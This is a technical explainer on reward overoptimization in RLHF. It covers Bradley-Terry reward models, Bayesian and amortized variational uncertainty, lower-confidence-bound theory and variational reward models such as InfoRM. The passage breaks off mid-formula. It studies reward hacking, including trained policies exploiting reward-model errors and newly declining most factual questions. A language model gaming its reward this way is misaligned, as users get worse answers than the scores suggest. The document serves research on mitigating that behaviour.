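# Can the Uncertainty of Amortized Variational Reward Models Guide Pessimistic Policy Optimization?

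## Reward models, their errors, and uncertainty from a single network pass

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. People, or an AI system standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$.

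A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some responses, and a policy trained to maximize its scores tends to produce those responses. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of each score and lower the score where the uncertainty is large. This can help only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. The method that takes the least compute is to have a single network output both the score and its uncertainty.

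### Learning a score from comparisons

People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, which is the practical case for comparisons that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey aimed at statisticians. The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

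$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score.

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that an annotator picks A 73 percent of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the other one. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability.

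Adding 5 to both scores leaves the difference at 1 and the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards, not their absolute level. A score of 2.0, or any interval around it, therefore means nothing until a zero point is chosen. A common choice is the average score of the untrained policy's responses.

In practice, developers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small "head" that outputs one number, then train the whole network on the comparisons.

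### Optimizing the score

With the reward model fixed, the usual training objective for the policy is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The expectation is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then average over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence.

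This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shows why reward errors matter. If the reward model scores one response a point higher than another, whether because the response is better or by mistake, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in favor of that response by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

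Best-of-N selection needs no training. It draws N responses from the policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound as about 4.5 nats for N = 256 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). KL divergence and N both measure optimization pressure, but only within one method, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in reward.

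### Overoptimization

It is expensive to check with people whether a higher score means a better response, because detecting small effects takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem with a synthetic design that later experiments have copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its score as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

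The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the learned reward kept climbing. For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for N up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier along the curve but did not improve the curve itself.

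A learned reward can be too optimistic because of random noise or because the policy produces responses unlike those in the training data. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both the gold reward and the noise normally distributed. Selecting for a high learned reward then selects partly for lucky noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward still rises, so noise of this kind cannot explain a decline. Gao and colleagues expected that the decline came mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where that holds. They inferred this explanation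 from the shape of the curves and did not measure it directly.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2022. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against Bradley-Terry reward models and judged the results by the average score of two larger gold models. After 600 steps, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. The two starting policies left 10 and 21 percent of neutral factual questions unanswered. After training against a reward model built on Llama, Meta's open model family, they left 67 and 98 percent unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

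Outright declines also still occur. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria as the training judge, instead of a Bradley-Terry model. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then slipped, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

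More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that any amount of selection could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by about 40 percent over this 500-fold increase in data. Retraining the reward model during policy optimization does not always prevent overoptimization either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that output only a score was overoptimized within 200 steps after every update.

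However, an inaccurate reward model does not necessarily harm the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a learned reward equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the rankings unchanged, so best-of-N does no harm. Errors cause damage when they correlate with what the optimization favours.

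### Two kinds of uncertainty

A pessimistic method needs an estimate of where such errors are likely. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce.

Disagreement between annotators is aleatoric. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues imitated this disagreement by drawing labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6 percent of their 300,000 labels contradicted the gold ranking. Even a reward model that reproduced every gold score exactly would fail to predict those labels.

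The uncertainty in the answer-length example is epistemic. A reward model trained without any very long answers has no basis for scoring one, and adding a few thousand comparisons of very long answers to its training data would fix that.

An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish these cases. A score difference near zero gives a predicted probability near 0.5 whether annotators split evenly on the pair or the pair is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) conclude that a reward model with a single output provides no measure of uncertainty, and that a penalty is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. The score of a response that divides annotators may be accurate, in which case there is no reason to lower it.

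### The posterior and the evidence lower bound

Bayesian statistics offers a definition of epistemic uncertainty. Call the unknown quantity $z$ (a reward, say, or a difference between two rewards) and the observed comparisons $D$. The prior $p(z)$ describes what is plausible before any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid z)$ is the probability of the observed choices if $z$ were the truth. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

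$$p(z \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(D)}.$$

For example, let $z$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose one annotator picks A. The likelihood of this label is $\sigma(z)$, and its overall probability is $p(D) = 1/2$ by symmetry. The posterior then has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.91, so one label moves the estimate a fair amount but makes it only slightly more certain. More labels on the same pair would reduce the uncertainty further.

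$p(D)$ is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible value of the unknowns. The integral is easy with one unknown. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains that when a deep network connects the unknowns to the data, the integral can't be computed exactly even in fairly simple cases.

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. Choose a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and look for the member $q(z)$ closest to the posterior. Measuring that closeness directly would require the posterior itself, but an identity gets round the obstacle:

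$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)}_{\text{ELBO}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(z \mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO) reduces the divergence between $q$ and the exact posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only quantities that can be computed directly or estimated by sampling.

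The expectation in the ELBO is the fit term. It is high when the values of $z$ to which $q$ gives high probability make the observed choices probable. The KL term is the divergence from $q$ to the prior. It penalizes every departure from the prior, including when $q$ becomes narrower than the data justify.

In the example with one label, suppose $q$ has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.91. Subtracting the KL term of 0.09 from the fit term of −0.60 gives an ELBO of −0.69, almost exactly $\log p(D) = \log \tfrac12$. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5 and the mean stays the same, the fit term improves to −0.54, but the KL term rises to 0.40 and the ELBO drops to −0.94. Without the KL term, the narrower distribution would score higher. Some training objectives multiply the KL term by a weight $\eta$. This example uses the standard value, $\eta = 1$.

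### One network for every input

Classical variational inference runs a separate optimization for every input. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), a systematic review, calls this memoryless because work on one observation contributes nothing to the next, and notes that the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. A policy in training produces new responses at every step, so optimizing separately for each one would be impractical.

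Amortized inference trains one network to output the answer to the search. For a reward model, in the simplest version, the network takes in the text of a prompt and a response and outputs two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the reward:

$$q_\phi(z \mid x, y) = \mathcal{N}\big(m_\phi(x,y),\; s_\phi(x,y)^2\big).$$

The weights $\phi$ are the same for all inputs. Training adjusts them to raise the ELBO across the whole dataset. Afterward, computing the uncertainty for a new response takes one pass through the network.

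An ensemble, the main alternative, trains several reward models and takes their disagreement as the uncertainty. Coste and colleagues used five. They consider the extra training to take relatively little compute, since each member starts from the same pretrained model, but all five must then score every response. The reinforcement learning runs of Wang and colleagues used 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, or 307,200 responses. Scoring them would take about 1.5 million passes with a five-member ensemble, compared with 307,200 for an amortized network the same size as one member.

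This saving can introduce two errors. If the exact posterior is not normal, even the best mean and standard deviation leave an error called the approximation gap. The network's output for a particular input may also be worse than that best pair, because one set of weights has to serve every input. This second error is the amortization gap, and *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference (2021)* notes that its size generally has to be determined by experiment.

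In many uses of amortized inference, the network takes as input the data that bear on the unknown quantity. The simple reward network above takes only a prompt and a response, and what it learned from the comparisons is stored in its weights. The forward pass does not count how many relevant comparisons there were, so for an unfamiliar response the standard deviation is also an extrapolation and can be wrong for the same reasons as the mean.

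Checks on held-out data can easily miss this. Suppose that 1 percent of the starting policy's responses are badly overrated and that their stated intervals exclude the true reward. On an average sample, these responses lower coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, by at most one percentage point. But if best-of-N draws 256 responses, the chance that at least one is of this kind is 92 percent, and best-of-N returns that response if its score is high enough. A penalty for uncertainty prevents this only if the stated uncertainty is large on those responses. Where it is too small, the pessimistic reward stays too high, and optimizing that reward steers the policy towards such responses.

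Good average coverage is therefore not sufficient evidence. Evaluations must show that an amortized variational reward model's uncertainty is accurate both on held-out responses like those it was trained on and on responses from a policy optimized against it.

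## What theory requires of the uncertainty behind a pessimistic policy

Once the comparisons have been collected and the reward model is fixed, a policy in training gets no further feedback on whether its new responses are good. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the offline setting, where the learner must use a fixed dataset without trying new actions, and they have proved a guarantee for pessimistic policies in it. The proof takes only a few lines, so it is easy to see which uncertainty estimates must be accurate, and on which responses.

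### The lower-confidence-bound guarantee

Write $r$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the learned one and $\Gamma(x,y)$ for the penalty. The pessimistic reward is $\tilde r = \hat r - \Gamma$. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, impose one condition on the penalty. With high probability over the draw of the dataset,

$$|\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)| \le \Gamma(x,y) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y \text{ at once.}$$

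Their theorem covers problems with many steps. A language model that writes one response and receives one reward is the one-step case, and the argument is simpler there. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes the pessimistic reward, and let $\pi$ be any policy to compare it with. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \tilde r] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\tilde r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\tilde r - r].$$

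The middle term is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\tilde r$. The last term is at most zero because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate, so $\tilde r$ never exceeds $r$. In the first term, $r - \tilde r$ equals $(r - \hat r) + \Gamma$, which is at most $2\Gamma$. Therefore

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Gamma].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the penalty for the comparison policy's responses. If the dataset covers good responses well, $\Gamma$ can be small on them, and the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as a policy that produces them. The dataset can cover all other responses poorly, provided the penalty on them is large enough. RLHF also subtracts a KL penalty, which increases the bound by at most $\beta$ times the comparison policy's divergence from the reference policy.

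The proof uses the condition in two places. The learned reward must not underestimate the true reward by more than $\Gamma$ on the comparison policy's responses, and it must not overestimate it by more than $\Gamma$ on the responses of $\hat\pi$. The second requirement is harder to meet because $\hat\pi$ and the errors come from the same data. Unbiased errors cancel out on average for a policy fixed in advance, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward tends to favor responses whose errors are positive.

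Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation" and illustrate it with a bandit, a problem with one situation and several actions. Each action's estimated value is the average of its observed rewards, which has variance $1/N$ after $N$ observations. Suppose every action is worth zero and one of them occurs only once in the dataset. Its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so a policy that takes the action with the highest estimate will often take this one only because there is so little data on it.

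If the condition fails on the responses of $\hat\pi$, the last term can be positive. It is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\max(\hat r - r - \Gamma,\, 0)\big],$$

which is the average overrating that the penalty missed. If the policy always gives a response that the model overrates by 7 points and the penalty is 1, this term is 6. Accurate uncertainty on other responses does nothing to reduce it.

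The aim is to find the smallest penalty that still bounds the error, because a very large penalty meets this condition but makes the resulting guarantee useless. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of such results, compares two valid penalties for problems with finitely many situations and actions. One depends only on the number of observations and the largest possible total reward, and the review calls it overly pessimistic. The other also uses the estimated variance of the outcomes, so it is smaller where outcomes vary little and gives a better guarantee.

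### The guarantee with preference data

Bandit theory usually assumes that the learner observes rewards, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extended the argument to comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the output of the layer below the reward head, held fixed while the head is trained.

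Their method fits $\theta$ to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood and draws a region around the estimate that contains the true $\theta$ with high probability. It then values each policy at the lowest average reward that any $\theta$ in the region would give it. Leaving out a small regularization term, the shortfall against the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;\cdot\; \Big\| \Sigma_D^{-1/2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x)) - v\big] \Big\|,$$

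with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first factor shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In the second, $\Sigma_D$ is the average outer product of the feature differences between compared responses. The factor is large if good responses differ from a baseline $v$ in directions that the comparisons seldom tested. As in the bandit, the best policy can be replaced by any other comparison policy on both sides.

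The uncertainty depends on the choice of baseline $v$. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them tests only the second feature, because the first is the same for both. With $v = 0$, the uncertainty about the first response can be arbitrarily large, since the comparisons contain no information about the weight of the shared feature. With the second response as the baseline, the uncertainty is at most 1. The extra uncertainty at $v = 0$ concerns only the absolute level of the rewards, but a network that outputs a standard deviation for the absolute reward can include it in that standard deviation.

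They also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons of the same kind the reward is fitted to. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

The constant $1/\gamma$ shows how conservative a guarantee of this type can be. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, it equals $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, which is about 5 for $R = 1$ and about 150 for $R = 5$. It grows with $R$ because an annotator who nearly always picks A gives little information about how much better A is. A penalty that used this constant literally would be very large for many reward models.

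The paper notes that the method may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, since the network's features change during training. It suggests substitutes, including the usual KL penalty, which tends to keep the policy where there are data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers another substitute, a penalty on responses that lie far from the starting policy's in a learned feature space, and argues that this is equivalent to pessimism. In an amortized variational reward model, the network's own standard deviation takes the place of $\Gamma$. No theorem of this kind shows that this standard deviation bounds the error, so experiments have to establish whether it does.

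### From a posterior to a penalty

The guarantee starts from a bound on the error. A variational reward model supplies a distribution instead, and one needs a rule for turning it into a single number. Hahami and colleagues derive one by imagining an adversary who may replace the model's distribution $p(r)$ for a given response with any other distribution $Q$, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the worst the adversary can do:

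$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

To solve this, define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z.$$

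Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and its smallest value is zero, at $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (The logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model is also written $\sigma$, but always with an argument.) Then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and

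$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tried on ensembles all follow from the general formula:

- **Mean aggregation** uses the average score $\mu$. It is the limit for very large $\beta$, when any change to the distribution costs the adversary too much.
- **Worst-case optimization** uses the lowest score in the ensemble. It is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, when changes cost nothing and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest member.
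- **Uncertainty-weighted optimization** uses $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$. It is the normal case with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, although in practice $\lambda$ is usually a free setting.

The variance rule can be badly wrong when the distribution is not normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6. At $\beta = 5$ the exact formula and the variance rule both give 1.24. At $\beta = 0.25$ the exact formula gives −0.60, but the variance rule gives −1.80, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is not enough to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71 percent for five members.

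The penalty is sensitive to the width the network outputs because it depends on the square of that width. If the correct $\sigma$ is 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the rule subtracts 1 point. If the network outputs 0.5 instead, the rule subtracts only 0.25. The effect on the policy is larger because the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ here too, the correct penalty divides the response's odds by 7.4, while the smaller one divides them by only 1.6.

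The two coefficients need not be equal. One controls how far the policy may move and the other how much the adversary may distort the reward, and Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity. They also show that the minus sign is an assumption. If one treats high reward as evidence of an optimal response and averages over the uncertainty by Bayes' rule, the result is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which favors uncertain responses.

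This effective reward is not a lower confidence bound either. A 90 percent interval around a normal estimate extends $1.645\,\sigma$ to each side. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is 0.82 points, but the variance penalty is only 0.25. The penalty reaches the edge of the interval only when $\sigma$ is at least $3.29\,\beta$. For smaller $\sigma$, the guarantee of Jin and colleagues does not apply at that confidence level, even if every stated $\sigma$ is correct.

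### What selection does to an estimate

Decision analysts call the underlying problem the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment when choosing among three options. It is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 if they are spaced two apart. (The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) The disappointment grows with the number of options. It is about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and would be about 2.8 for best-of-N with 256 equally good responses.

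Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the same essay quotes, is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by their posterior means. This pulls noisy estimates towards the prior more than precise ones. It works because, as the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1994, "the posterior distribution of any quantity is the same" whether one chose it in advance or after seeing the data (quoted in Senn, 2008, *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*). The selection rule uses only the data, so once the data are known, knowing which option was selected adds no information.

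Senn checked this by simulation. Each run drew ten true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and measured each with an error variance of 4. In theory, the average true value rises by 0.2 for each unit of measured value. The simulated slope was 0.19 for measurements picked at random and 0.20 for the highest measurement in each run.

An exact posterior under a correct model stays calibrated after any amount of selection. Its 90 percent intervals contain the true reward of the selected response 90 percent of the time, averaged over the situations that the prior describes. A policy that maximizes the posterior mean then also maximizes average reward, so a further penalty cannot raise that average and may lower it. The argument for pessimism in reward modeling is largely that the posterior is not exact, or that a bad outcome matters more than a good one of the same size.

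A wrong prior does far more damage after selection than before it. Senn gives a case in which the best of 100 drug compounds measures 3 and the rest average 1, with an error variance of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1. If the compounds' true values are independent, the posterior mean for the best one is 2. If all the compounds share a single true value, it is about 1.0. Both priors imply the same distribution for any single compound, so checking compounds one at a time could not distinguish them. Dawid notes more generally, in a remark that accompanies Senn (2013), *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when selection involves optimization.

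### An example with 1,000 responses

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 candidate responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores each response with a normally distributed error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 900 ordinary responses and 3 for the other 100, which are unlike the training data. The model's estimate of this standard deviation is 0.5 for all 1,000.

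Its 90 percent intervals extend 0.82 points either side of the score. They contain the true reward for 90 percent of the ordinary responses and 22 percent of the unfamiliar ones, so the average coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.22 \approx 0.83.$$

That falls short of 90 percent, but not by an alarming amount.

If we select the response with the highest score, it will be an unfamiliar one more than 9,999 times in 10,000. Scores of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$, and the highest of 900 averages about 3.6. Scores of unfamiliar responses have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.16$, and the highest of 100 averages about 7.9. True rewards account for only a tenth of the variance in unfamiliar responses' scores, so on average only a tenth of the selected response's score reflects its true reward. That true reward therefore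 averages 0.8, about 7 points below the score, and the response's stated interval contains it less than once in 10,000 selections.

Raising the model's uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.65 widens every interval by the same factor and restores average coverage over the 1,000 responses to 90 percent. Coverage is about 97 percent for the ordinary responses and about 28 percent for the unfamiliar ones. The same response still ranks first, and its interval still misses by about 6 points.

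If we repeat the exercise with the correct error for each response and center the intervals on the scores, coverage is 90 percent for each response considered on its own, but about 7 percent for the top-scored response because of the optimizer's curse. Adding the prior raises that to 90 percent. The posterior mean is a tenth of the score for an unfamiliar response, with a standard deviation of 0.95, and four fifths of the score for an ordinary one, with a standard deviation of 0.45. This centers the interval for the top-scored response near its average true reward of 0.8. A policy that chooses the highest posterior mean would almost always pick an ordinary response instead, and get an average true reward of 2.9.

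A lower confidence bound can lead to the same choice without a prior, but only if the intervals hold for all 1,000 responses at once, as the proof requires. The margin for a single 90 percent interval is 1.645 standard deviations. If we subtract only that much, an unfamiliar response still ranks first about half the time, even when the standard deviations are correct. For all the intervals to hold together with 90 percent probability, the margin has to be about 3.9 standard deviations, and an ordinary response then almost always ranks first.

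### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

An error of scale, in which every standard deviation is wrong by the same factor, is easy to correct. Suppose a model's standard deviations are all half the correct values, 0.25 for the ordinary responses in the example and 1.5 for the unfamiliar ones. Doubling the coefficient of a penalty proportional to $\sigma$, or quadrupling the coefficient of a penalty proportional to $\sigma^2$, gives exactly the same penalties as the correct values would. Someone tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error would make this correction without knowing about the error, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may be doing this. They point out that calibration becomes essential if $\lambda$ is instead fixed at $1/(2\beta)$.

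For the model that gives every response a stated width of 0.5, any penalty based on the widths lowers all 1,000 scores by the same amount, so the choice is the same at every value of $\lambda$. If the stated widths were 0.5 for the ordinary responses and 0.4 for the unfamiliar ones, raising $\lambda$ would favor the unfamiliar ones even more. Both are ranking errors, because responses with larger errors do not get larger stated widths. Changing $\lambda$ cannot fix them, and neither can any fixed curve that converts stated widths into corrected ones, because such a curve gives the same correction to any two responses with the same stated width.

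A model can also fall between these cases, with its uncertainties in the right order but the wrong proportions. If it assigns a $\sigma$ of 0.5 to the ordinary responses and 1.0 to the unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar ones get a larger penalty, but the difference is far too small. Removing an average winning margin of 4.3 points takes a coefficient on $\sigma$ above about 8.7. That works here because there are only two groups. With a full range of $\sigma$ values, so large a coefficient would also push the policy away from good responses whose uncertainty is only moderate.

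Simulations in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) show how much a correct ranking can help. The starting policy chose at random among three actions, the worst of which had by far the noisiest estimate. Over 1,000 draws of the estimates, a policy that ignored the variances ended up worse than the starting policy 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for one that used them. However, the second policy had the true variances, and the paper's proof that such a policy is safer also assumes known variances, along with independent normal errors.

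Most of the benefit disappears when the variances are similar. An earlier version of the work, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), *Towards Reliable Alignment*, simulated 1,000 responses. With error variances between 3 and 100, using the variances cut the standard deviation of the policy's true return from 0.13 to 0.04 and barely changed the average. With variances between 70 and 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. An uncertainty estimate helps to the extent that errors differ between responses and the estimate captures those differences.

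Only differences in uncertainty between responses to the same prompt affect the optimal policy. The policy's probabilities sum to one for each prompt separately, so a penalty that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. If a network gives every response to a given prompt the same uncertainty, its penalty therefore has no effect on the optimal policy. Such a network could still distinguish familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones and score well on a calibration test that pools all prompts.

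## Variational reward models for language models: how they are built and tested

InfoRM, AVA, BNRM and VRM are four recent reward models that could each supply the uncertainty estimates a pessimistic penalty needs in a single network pass. They were mostly designed to stop the reward model from relying on superficial features such as length, and most of the published results concern that aim.

In all four models, a language model serves as the encoder, which reads the text and outputs the parameters of a distribution over hidden quantities called latent variables. A decoder then turns values of these variables into a score, except in AVA, where the reward itself is the latent variable and no decoder is needed. The loss includes a KL term, as in the ELBO. During training, three of the models sample latent values by applying a fixed formula to outside noise. For a normal distribution with mean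 $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the formula is $m + s\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal, so ordinary gradient steps can adjust both $m$ and $s$.

### InfoRM and the distance from familiar responses

InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues, tries to keep only the information in a response that helps to predict which response people prefer. Its latent variable is a vector $z$, and its objective is

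$$\max\; I(z; \text{preference}) - \eta\, I(\text{text}; z \mid \text{preference}),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Neither term is computable for long texts, so the model optimizes a bound. The encoder reads the prompt and response and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of $z$. A small network $g$ turns a sampled $z$ into a reward. If the annotator preferred A to B, the loss is

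$$-\log\sigma\big(g(z_A) - g(z_B)\big) + \eta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_A)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_B)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The KL term penalizes information. A coordinate with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ adds $\tfrac12(m^2 + s^2 - 1) - \log s$ nats to it. A coordinate that carries no information has $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, and adds nothing. One with $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ adds 0.82 nats. At $\eta = 0.1$ that raises the loss for one response by 0.08, so training keeps the signal only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than that. Signals that seldom improve the predictions, such as a formatting quirk, tend to be replaced by noise.

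The 2025 version adds a way to detect overoptimized responses. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the responses of trained policies as "reward-hacked" if they showed familiar symptoms of overoptimization. In the latent space, these responses lay far from those of the starting policy. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

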